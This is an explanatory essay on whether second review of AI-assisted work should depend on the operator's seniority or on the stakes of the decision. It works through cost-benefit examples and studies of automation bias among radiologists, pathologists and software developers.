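# Should Oversight of AI-Assisted Work Depend on the Seniority of the User or the Stakes of the Decision?

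## What does it mean to tier oversight by person or by stakes?

Organisations that use AI systems to write software, draft legal filings or read medical scans usually want a second person to check some of the work. They rarely have enough reviewers to check all of it, so they need a rule for choosing. One common rule tiers oversight by person, so that a new employee's work gets more checking than a senior colleague's. Another tiers it by stakes, meaning how bad an error would be, whoever made it.

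An AI system writes forty lines of code that make an online shop retry a failed card payment after a minute. If the code is wrong, the shop may charge customers twice. In one case, an engineer three weeks into the job submits the change. In another, the head of the team gives the same AI system the same instruction and submits the same forty lines. Which submission should a second person review?

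The lines are identical, so either both versions contain the bug or neither does, and a double charge costs customers the same in both. Many teams would still choose to review the new engineer's version. The name on the change is only evidence about whether the code is correct. The head of the team knows the payment code and would probably have spotted and fixed a mistake, so the fact that she submitted the lines unchanged is some reason to think they are correct. The strength of that evidence depends on whether she read them.

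### Oversight and two ways to ration it

Oversight here means any check on a piece of work by someone other than the person responsible for it. The operator is the person who uses an AI system to produce the work or reach the decision, in this case the new engineer or the head of the team. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly, as deliberate human activity to reduce an AI system's risks by monitoring it and intervening. One of its examples is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a patient. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarises a talk in which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg said that, under the EU's AI Act, the overseer may be the employee who uses the system. These are checks on the AI. If the radiologist is also responsible for the report, her correction is not oversight as defined here, because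 nobody else has checked her work.

A check can come at different times. In a second review, a colleague who did not produce the work reads the forty lines and approves them before they go live. In monitoring, someone watches the payment logs on the first day and withdraws the change if double charges appear. In sampling, someone reads twenty of the team's changes at the end of the month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead sorts oversight by the human's position: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

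Approval can stop an error before it does harm, but someone has to read every item. Sampling takes less of reviewers' time and shows how often a team's work goes wrong, but it comes too late to prevent an error such as a customer paying twice. For AI agents carrying out long chains of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible and recommends a mixture of approval points, monitoring and review in batches.

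Tiering means giving some work more oversight than other work. Person-based tiering sets the amount by the operator's rank, credentials, experience or track record, while stakes-based tiering sets it by the possible consequences of the work, whoever did it. The two often give the same result. Both require review when a new engineer makes a payment change, and both let the head of the team correct a spelling mistake on a help page without review. They differ when the new engineer corrects the spelling mistake, which only person-based tiering sends to a reviewer, and when the head makes the payment change, which only stakes-based tiering sends to a reviewer. Most of the argument between the two approaches is about cases like the head's payment change, where skipping review can do far more harm than wasting a few minutes checking a spelling correction.

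### What "seniority" can mean

"Senior" can refer to at least four different facts about the head of the team. Her rank is her place in the hierarchy, and it often brings an override right, the power to pass work without the required review or to switch the requirement off. A credential, such as a medical licence, board certification or admission to the bar, shows that the holder met some standard on some date. Years of experience measure time spent. A track record is the measured results of a person's or a system's past work of the same kind.

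A person's rank, experience and recent record can easily differ. Someone who has managed people for six years may have high rank and long experience but no recent record of writing payment code. The record also needs to be for the same kind of work, because twenty years of writing sound code by hand doesn't show that someone can catch an AI system's mistakes.

Only a track record measures errors directly. Organisations use the other three because they already know them, whereas building a track record requires someone to check enough of a person's output to count the errors. An organisation that exempts its senior people from review and does not sample their work afterwards learns only about the errors that cause serious problems.

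*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approves some code changes without human review, with different requirements for human and automated authors. A human author qualifies partly through role, experience and responsibility for the code concerned. An automated source of AI-written changes must have sixty days with no production incidents (failures in the live service), few reversals, few rejections by humans, and enough completed changes to make the figures meaningful. The Singapore Consensus applies the same idea to AI agents, whose developers can relax approval requirements as performance data come in. A company could hold its human authors to a similar test, but their rank is much easier to look up.

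### Stakes are only half of risk

Stakes are how bad an error would be, based on its severity, how many people it would affect, and whether anyone could undo it. Risk combines stakes with the likelihood of an error. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Many schemes called "risk-based" mostly measure how likely something is to go wrong. Meta's Diff Risk Score, for example, is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a code change (a "diff") is to cause trouble, chiefly a production incident. The score reflects severity a little, since a harmless mistake presumably doesn't count as an incident, but it can't distinguish a ten-minute outage from a permanent loss of customers' data. Meta addresses some of this by other means, and excludes some code from automatic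 approval because of the kind of code it is, including code within the scope of SOX, the US financial-reporting law.

By contrast, as the Johner Institute explains, the medical software standard IEC 62304 sorts software by the harm it could do, from class A, where no injury is possible, up to class C. The class determines how much documentation and testing the manufacturer must do. A manufacturer that doesn't classify its software has to treat all of it as class C, so not knowing the stakes leads to more checking.

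Oversight labelled "risk-based" can still be tiered by person. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 more. Reviewers there often decided how closely to read a change from the author's seniority, expertise and quality of past work, all of which bear on how likely an error is. One interviewee instead used the author's identity to judge the stakes, and gave a colleague's changes more attention because "this guy works on these critical areas".

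### Exempting authors and qualifying reviewers

Organisations may exempt senior people's own work from review, or they may require reviewers to be senior. These two uses of seniority need different evidence.

Several sources support requiring reviewers to have expertise. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that oversight usually goes to subject experts or people trained in how AI systems fail, since both monitoring and intervening take expert judgement. Gaube and colleagues illustrate their framework with a senior radiologist who audits other people's diagnoses. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to a talk by Lauber-Rönsberg that Langer and colleagues summarise.

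None of this bears on whether the senior radiologist's own diagnoses can go unreviewed. To test whether reviewers should be senior, a hospital could give the same flawed work to senior and junior reviewers and count the errors each group catches. Testing whether senior authors can do without review would mean counting the errors that a second reader still finds in their finished work. A person could do very well on the first test and only moderately on the second, because an author who has accepted the AI system's answer has already missed the mistake once. A hospital can require senior reviewers for everybody, including other seniors. If it instead exempts senior staff from review and also makes them the only reviewers, the people best able to catch an error never check one another's work.

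Both engineers in the shop can rely on the AI system too much or too little. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, as when the engineer submits the faulty forty lines. It is also called automation bias, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe as leaning too heavily on automated output and discounting evidence against it. In one experiment they cite, people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when correcting took extra effort. Underreliance is rejecting correct output, as when the head of the team distrusts forty good lines, rewrites them by hand, and introduces the double charge herself.

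Reviewers who use AI tools can also rely on them too much. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of the developers who answered the question said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Adding a second reviewer therefore does not guarantee an independent judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases where the human agreed with the AI, to find out who has been approving work without reading it.

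### Why the question became pressing

For a long time, software teams could read most of what they wrote. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says this was because a senior engineer happened to be able to read code faster than a junior could write it. AI coding agents ended that by producing a thousand lines in seconds, while people read no faster than before.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measured the effects of AI tools using work records from 718 firms up to March 2026, comparing firms that adopted the tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents raised the lines of code written by 30% and pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review) by 23%. Finished output did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the submitted code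 needed revision.

Surveys from the second half of 2026 are consistent with this. Newman and colleagues found that 56% of developers had more difficulty keeping up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, while 22% had less. They also found that 47% of developers reported an increase in reviews that were less thorough than they wanted, while 19% reported a decrease. At Meta, where the amount of code in a typical human-submitted change had roughly doubled in a year, the share of changes reviewed within a day was falling. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored that survey and has an interest in the answer, but Chen and Stratton's work records point the same way.

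A few organisations avoid the choice. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and from the Debian operating-system project that require human review of every change. At the other extreme, they cite a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. Everyone in between has to decide what goes unread. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that a process needs and the oversight it gets. When reviewers cannot close the gap, a tiering rule determines which work gets less oversight than it needs. Few organisations seem to have a settled rule. In Kerner's report, only 14% of respondents said that their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently.

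### The opening case for each side

The argument for tiering oversight by person starts from the scarcity of reviewers' time. Experts should make fewer mistakes in their field, so an hour spent reviewing their work will usually find fewer problems than an hour spent on a beginner's. AI assistance may widen this difference. Newman and colleagues' interviewees described AI-written changes that pass every automated test but break something elsewhere, which only a person who knows the product would foresee. One interviewee thought the problem was worse when the author is a junior engineer or comes from another team. The head of the shop's team, for example, might see at once that the payment provider already retries failed charges, which the new engineer has no way of knowing. Review also teaches beginners, although 62% of developers in the survey said it now feels less like mentoring than it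 used to, while 19% disagreed. The rule is also easy to apply, since every change has a named author.

The argument for tiering oversight by stakes is that the harm from a mistake depends on the decision, and a customer who is charged twice loses the same amount whoever submitted the code. For illustration, suppose the head of the team gets one change in a hundred wrong and the new engineer gets one in twenty wrong, whatever the subject. A bad payment change costs the shop £50,000, and a bad help page costs it £10. Without review, the shop then loses an average of £500 on each payment change from the head and 50p on each help page from the new engineer, which is a thousandfold difference even though the head makes mistakes a fifth as often.

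AI has also made a trusted colleague's name on a change weaker evidence that the code is sound. Reviewers who used to relax with that colleague's code can no longer tell how much of it the colleague has read, and one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees now gives every change "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". But overstretched reviewers cannot examine everything that closely, so they would still have to pick out the changes that could do serious damage. Such a change is easy to spot when the file name includes "payment", but much harder when it is in a logging tool that the payment system uses.

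## When is a second review worth its cost?

A second review is worth having when the loss it prevents, on average, is bigger than what it costs. Let p be the chance that a piece of work contains a serious error, q the chance that the reviewer catches the error if there is one, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the review, which is mostly the reviewer's time. Review pays when

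p × q × L > c

Suppose a code change has a 4% chance of containing a serious error, a reviewer would catch half of such errors, and one that got through would cost $1,000. The review then prevents an average loss of 0.04 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $20. At $100 an hour for the reviewer's time, the review is worth doing if it takes less than twelve minutes.

Seniority mainly affects p, and stakes are L. Since the formula multiplies the two, whichever varies more usually determines which work should get a second review. In the online shop that was L, because the losses differed by a factor of 5,000 and the two engineers' error rates by a factor of five.

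### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team makes 100 changes with the help of an AI system. Juniors make serious errors in 4% of their changes and seniors in 2%. A reviewer catches half of the errors from each group.

| Author | Loss if wrong (L) | Changes | Saving per review | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | $1,000 | 60 | $20 | $1,200 |
| Junior | $100,000 | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
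| Senior | $1,000 | 20 | $10 | $200 |
| Senior | $100,000 | 15 | $1,000 | $15,000 |

Reviewing everything the juniors do takes 65 reviews and saves $11,200. Reviewing every high-stakes change takes 20 reviews and saves $25,000.

Both rules cover the juniors' five high-stakes changes, which account for $10,000 of the saving. The junior rule adds 60 reviews of minor changes, worth $1,200 altogether, and the stakes rule adds 15 reviews of seniors' high-stakes changes, worth $15,000. Those 15 reviews would be worth less than $1,200 only if seniors erred in under 0.16% of changes, a twenty-fifth of the junior rate. These figures leave out the cost of reviewers' time. If a review costs more than about $27, the junior rule's 45 extra reviews cost more than $1,200, and the stakes rule comes out ahead even if seniors never make a mistake.

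A twenty-fivefold difference in p is unlikely when everyone uses the same AI system. If the system's drafts are equally likely to be wrong for juniors and seniors, p differs only because seniors catch more of the AI's mistakes before submitting. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted hidden defects in an AI coding agent's work. Self-described beginners left 83% of them unfixed and advanced programmers left 43%, though the groups had only six and seven people. If juniors miss 83% of mistakes, seniors would have to miss only about 3% for their p to be a twenty-fifth of the juniors'.

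The company would also find it hard to show that seniors make so few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a formula for the number of clean audits needed to establish a low error rate. To be 95% confident that seniors err in under 0.16% of changes, the company would have to audit about 1,870 of their changes without finding a serious error. Seniors make 35 of every hundred changes in the example, so the company would need about 5,300 changes in total to have that many to audit. If the auditors caught only half of the errors, they would need to audit roughly twice as many senior changes.

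Managers like to judge review by the number of errors it catches, and the junior rule does better on that measure. It catches 1.3 errors per hundred changes on average, compared with 0.25 for the stakes rule. But a team that chose the junior rule for this reason would save less than half as much money as it would with the stakes rule.

Tax auditors face the same choice. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used data from real audits of randomly chosen US taxpayers from 2010 to 2014 to compare ways of choosing about 1.1 million returns to audit each year. Choosing the people most likely to have understated their tax would recover between $3 billion and $6 billion, depending on the model. Choosing by the expected amount of the understatement would recover about $10.2 billion, but 20% to 23% of the people audited would owe nothing extra, compared with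 3.5% to 12.8% under the first method.

The result changed when Black and colleagues fixed the auditing budget in dollars rather than the number of audits. Audits of the highest earners could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, so ranking by expected amount alone recovered only $2.2 billion, while ranking by probability recovered $3.7 billion. Ranking by expected amount per dollar of audit cost recovered the most, $21.1 billion. For a software team, L alone is therefore a poor guide if high-stakes changes take far longer to review. But in the worked example, a senior's high-stakes change could take almost 50 times as long to review as a junior's minor one and still give a better return on the reviewer's time.

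### Published models of the same decision

The closest published model is probably Bartolucci and Vivo's (2026), in *Queue & AI*. It describes a team that checks AI drafts while other work waits in a queue. A reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and reads it properly only if that probability is above θ/(κK). Here θ is the cost of a unit of the reviewer's time, κ is the rate at which review time removes the risk, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. The condition can be rearranged as probability × κ × K > θ, which is the inequality above with the catch rate and the cost both measured per unit of time.

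Their model also allows the length of a review to vary. Above the threshold, the best reading time grows with the logarithm of the risk, so each doubling of the risk adds the same number of minutes. The model also makes c depend on how busy the reviewers are, because every minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it. In one of their numerical illustrations, risky drafts become more common, the queue gets longer, and the threshold for reading a draft rises from about an 11% chance of error to about 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of error, which would have been read before, now goes through unread. This counts against any rule that fills the queue with quick reviews. The 60 minor junior changes in the example take up reviewing time themselves and also raise c for careful review of the other 20.

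Lijo models a person checking an AI draft and reaches a similar threshold. If a defect takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if missed, checking saves time whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Lijo also finds that, when drafts are wrong often enough, overestimating their reliability tenfold loses nearly five times as much as underestimating it tenfold. A company unsure how good its senior staff are therefore has some reason to lean towards checking their work.

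Factories developed an older version of this test for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the "all-or-none rule" of W. Edwards Deming, the quality-control statistician: under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part in a delivery or none. If the inspector is perfect, q is 1, and inspection is worthwhile when p is greater than c/L. Likewise, if one change in a group with the same p, q and L is worth reviewing, they all are. Reading a tenth of the seniors' minor changes can therefore be justified as a way to estimate p, but not by the errors it catches.

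Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called learning to defer, in which a system decides case by case whether to answer or hand over to a human expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) assigns a penalty to each choice, and the penalty for deferring depends on what the expert would say about that case. Deferring to an expert who is bad at some kind of case therefore carries a high penalty, even if the consultation itself is free. Unlike a second reviewer, the expert in this setup answers in place of the system and does not check its answer.

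Review can also introduce errors. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) recommends recording how often reviewers change correct output, as well as how often they catch errors and how often they accept them. If p is very low, most of a reviewer's "corrections" could be changes to correct output, and c should include the harm they do. This is a decent argument for not requiring a second review when real experts do routine work.

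### Who gets the difficult work?

The example uses one error rate for everything seniors do. But a team may give them the changes most likely to go wrong, in which case their skill lowers p while the difficulty of the work raises it.

Before AI coding agents, studies of open-source software found that experienced developers introduced fewer bugs on some projects and more on others. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) reports that in most of the projects examined, the share of a developer's changes that introduced bugs fell with experience. *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs* (2018) compares two projects in more detail. Experienced developers on Spring Boot usually made simpler changes and introduced fewer bugs, while those on RxJava usually made more complex changes and introduced more.

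So a senior's overall error rate can be too high or too low for a particular kind of change, and p should be the error rate for the kind under review. Suppose the seniors' 15 high-stakes changes are also hard, and the chance of an error in each is 4%. Reviewing them then saves $30,000 instead of $15,000, even though the seniors' ability hasn't changed.

### How often do reviewers catch the error?

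The 50% in the example may be too high. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%, even though the instructions had warned them that the automated checks covered only basic functionality. They were operators, not second reviewers, but they also had to find a mistake in code they had not written. Asking reviewers how sure they are won't help much in estimating q. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect and rated their confidence, the rating was four or five out of five.

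If q is the same for everybody's work, it scales both savings equally, so its value doesn't affect which rule saves more. It would matter if reviewers went easier on seniors. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, each randomly attributed to a "Principal" or a "Level 1" engineer. The engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure under the senior label, but they left about as many comments either way, so the experiment does not show that they missed more bugs. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 37 students reviewing code and found that a senior or junior label changed where they looked but not how well they did.

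Reviewers might also have a sensible reason to put less effort into reviewing a senior's work. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the best reading time falls as the perceived risk falls, so a reviewer who thinks that seniors rarely err should read their changes faster. But the reviewer may be wrong about how often seniors err. Lijo tested the effect of such a mistake with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter erred ten times less often than it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

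Deference would have to be extreme to reverse the result of the worked example. With everything else unchanged, the stakes rule saves more as long as reviewers catch at least 4% of seniors' errors. A company can also try to raise a low q. Butler and colleagues question whether review tools should show the author's seniority. Deference to a project's leader is harder to remove, since colleagues may recognise the leader's work without a label.

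A bigger worry is that a reviewer who thinks like the operator, or who asks the same AI system, may miss the same errors the operator missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models review 30 documents and programs containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Part of the gain may have come from the other company's model being a better reviewer, because two reviews by that model did not do significantly worse than one review by each model.

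A second AI review doesn't help much if the relevant fact isn't in the code. In the experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer caught every textbook programming bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. On bugs that broke an industry convention, its catch rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how clearly the convention could be inferred from the code. One program estimated interest rates by the wrong method. In all five reviews, the AI objected to an assumption about sorted data but judged the method correct. A human reviewer who knew finance would have had a much better chance of catching the error.

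Companies should pick reviewers for their ability to review. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites earlier research in which the reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects a review found. But being good at the work doesn't always mean being good at checking it. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) describes two AI models that each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. When they reviewed a third model's answers, one ended up with 51 more correct answers than the other.

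### What juniors learn from review

The formula leaves out teaching, which may be a major reason to review a beginner's code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human inspection of code, but it reports that earlier studies consistently found knowledge transfer to be a valued result. One study it cites concluded that reviews at Microsoft mostly do not find deep bugs and are valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

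If T is the value of what the author learns, a review is worthwhile when p × q × L + T > c. If a $50 review of a junior's minor change prevents only $20 in losses, it is still worthwhile when the lesson is worth more than $30. That could easily be true in someone's first months, and the lesson also lowers p on later work.

This is a good reason to add reviews of junior work, but not to stop reviewing the seniors' high-stakes changes, since those reviews cost $50 each and still return twenty times that. Teaching also doesn't require a reviewer to approve every change before it goes live. A senior could go through a week's minor changes with the junior on a Friday afternoon.

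### When tiering by person wins

Person-based tiering is the right rule when the stakes are similar across the work but error rates differ a lot between people. Suppose every change could cost $10,000 if it went wrong, and a review costs $150. With the error rates from the example, a review saves $200 on average for a junior's change and $100 for a senior's, so the company should review only the juniors' work. A team that uses AI to answer refund requests of up to $50 is in roughly this position, with smaller amounts.

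When stakes vary, reviewing all junior work and nothing else can be the best policy only if the ratio of juniors' error rate to seniors' is larger than the ratio of the highest stakes to the lowest. This assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching everyone's errors and that every review costs the same. In the worked example, juniors err twice as often as seniors, and the highest stakes are a hundred times the lowest. If a review costs between $20 and $1,000, the best policy there is to review all the high-stakes changes and nothing else. Below $20, the juniors' minor changes are also worth reviewing, and above $1,000, only the juniors' high-stakes changes are.

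The other argument for tiering by person is that nobody can tell which changes are dangerous. In the example, though, the stakes rule saves more than the junior rule as long as the team recognises at least 45% of the high-stakes changes, whoever made them. If the team can't recognise any of them, it has to rely on p, and checking juniors looks like the obvious choice.

That holds only if juniors and seniors do a similar mix of work. In the example, seniors make 15 of the 20 high-stakes changes. If a company knew only the author's rank, it would save an average of $172 by reviewing a junior's change and $434 by reviewing a senior's, so its best rule based on rank would be to review seniors' changes first.

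## Do experienced people over-rely on AI less than beginners?

The worked example assumed that seniors make serious errors half as often as juniors. The actual ratio depends largely on how well each group catches the AI system's mistakes. Most experiments on this involve doctors. The results suggest that experienced people follow wrong AI advice less often than beginners, but still often enough for a second reader to find mistakes.

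Rejecting correct advice causes errors too, and both kinds of mistake count towards p, the chance of a serious error:

p = e × m + (1 − e) × r

Here e is how often the AI is wrong, m is the chance that the finished work is wrong when the AI is wrong, and r is the chance that the finished work is wrong when the AI is right. Overreliance raises m, and underreliance raises r. Experience could easily lower m and raise r, so even if seniors rely on AI less, they may not make fewer errors.

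### Experienced pathologists rely on AI less

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first alone, then again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

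The researchers scored reliance from 0, for ignoring the AI, to 1, for adopting its estimate. An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI say 40%, and ended at 30% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.51. It fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15), which puts the most experienced group about 0.18 below the least experienced. But only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

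Rosbach and colleagues warn that experts who rely less on AI may also fail to use good advice. Their score can't show this, because it rises just as much when someone moves towards a correct estimate as towards a wrong one. It also counts any change between the two rounds, in either direction, so an expert whose estimates are steadier from one fortnight to the next would score lower even when giving the AI just as much attention.

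The study also counted harmful changes. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of 25% can lead to a misleading result. In 38 of the 560 decisions, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side without the AI ended up on the wrong side with it. In 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. So although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, it caused more errors at the 25% threshold than it corrected. Rosbach and colleagues do not break these changes down by experience, but 15 of the 28 participants had worked in the field for more than 15 years, so beginners can't account for many of them.

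### Experts also turn down good advice

An experiment on personal finance shows how much people can under-rely on AI. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Whenever the AI gave advice, the advice was sound.

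Among participants who received AI advice on every decision, those who rated their own financial skill highly switched to the AI's choice 38.2% of the time on the last two decisions, while everyone else switched 73.4% of the time. The 38.2% figure makes refusing the advice look slightly more harmful than it was. Each decision had two good options, and the AI sometimes recommended one to a person who had already picked the other. That person lost nothing by refusing.

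The self-rated experts also seemed to tire of the advice. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted the AI's correction 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% of the time later. This drop could be due to chance (p = 0.08). But other participants had an AI that sometimes declined to advise, and the self-rated experts among them accepted 67.2% of later corrections. Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing advice on every decision tires confident people. Since the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment can't show whether self-rated experts would have been better at rejecting it.

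The "experts" here were people who rated their own skill highly, and few of them may have worked in finance. Wolczynski and colleagues also review similar findings among professionals. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who dismissed it were more likely to make a wrong diagnosis. Professional forecasters gave algorithms less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. In one study, two of three groups of radiologists stopped using the AI's results because they were so hard to reconcile with their own readings.

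*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. Underreliance may also help to explain this result.

This matters more as AI systems get better. Suppose, with invented figures, that when the AI is wrong, juniors get 80% of cases wrong and seniors 50%, and that when it is right, juniors get 2% wrong and seniors 4%. Seniors would make fewer errors overall only if the AI were wrong in more than about 6% of cases. With a more accurate AI, juniors would make fewer errors than seniors because they agree with it more often.

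### How often do experts follow wrong advice?

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in flight simulators. Some pilots missed a problem because the automation didn't flag it (an omission error), and some followed a faulty prompt (a commission error). The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives an error rate of around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias in 2010 and concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

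Later work confirms that experts are vulnerable, but also shows that experience gives some protection. The clearest figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right on the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

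| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong one 54.5% of the time. Moderately experienced radiologists were only five percentage points more accurate than inexperienced ones in these cases, so most of the benefit appeared only among the very experienced.

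A rating counted as wrong whenever the category was wrong, so these figures are not rates of missed cancer. The AI was also simulated. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the radiologists were responding to what they believed was a new AI product.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later pilot study, from July 2026, in which ten mammogram readers read cases alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software. On cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% alone and 39% with the software. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely when using the software. When the software raised a false alarm, however, the readers were better at ruling out cancer than they had been alone. Senior staff may therefore be more easily misled when an AI tool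 misses a problem than when it raises a false alarm, though the study does not compare readers by experience.

Doctors also follow the mistakes of language models, which add fluent explanations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with good advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors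 used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer 17 times, or about 35% of the time.

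Neither trial's main results show whether senior doctors resisted bad advice better than junior ones. Other evidence is limited but mostly agrees with the mammography experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, says that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. A study of 42 orthopaedic doctors, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, found no significant difference between intermediate and senior doctors in how much a language model helped them (P = 0.10). The sample was too small to rule out a difference and included no junior doctors.

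### Why do the results vary so much?

Some of the variation comes from researchers using different denominators. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists adopted an AI error to harmful effect in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. The 35% in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study is a share of only the cases in which the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right. The doctors in that study changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 23 of all 736 decisions, or about 3%.

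The share of all decisions in which people follow wrong advice shows how much harm to expect from a particular AI system at its current accuracy. The share of wrong advice that people follow is closer to m and is more informative about the people. A low rate of harm may only mean that the AI was seldom wrong, and then it is no evidence that the operators would notice if the system got worse or was given unfamiliar cases.

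The way the AI presents its answer can matter more than who is reading it. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. That difference is 57 percentage points, compared with 26 between the least and most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. The comparison is loose, since doctors who were already starting to accept the AI's answer may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, a company that gives its senior staff a tool with convincing references could lose whatever protection it expected from their experience.

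Explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations of the AI's reasoning.

Time pressure also weakens the advantage of experience. In the pathology study, the ten-second countdown raised the average reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54, about as much as one step of experience lowered it. Harmful changes were no more common under the countdown, but they were worse: the experts' estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown only crudely imitates a busy day. But senior people are often the busiest in a team, so an experiment that gives everyone plenty of time may underestimate how much they over-rely on AI at work.

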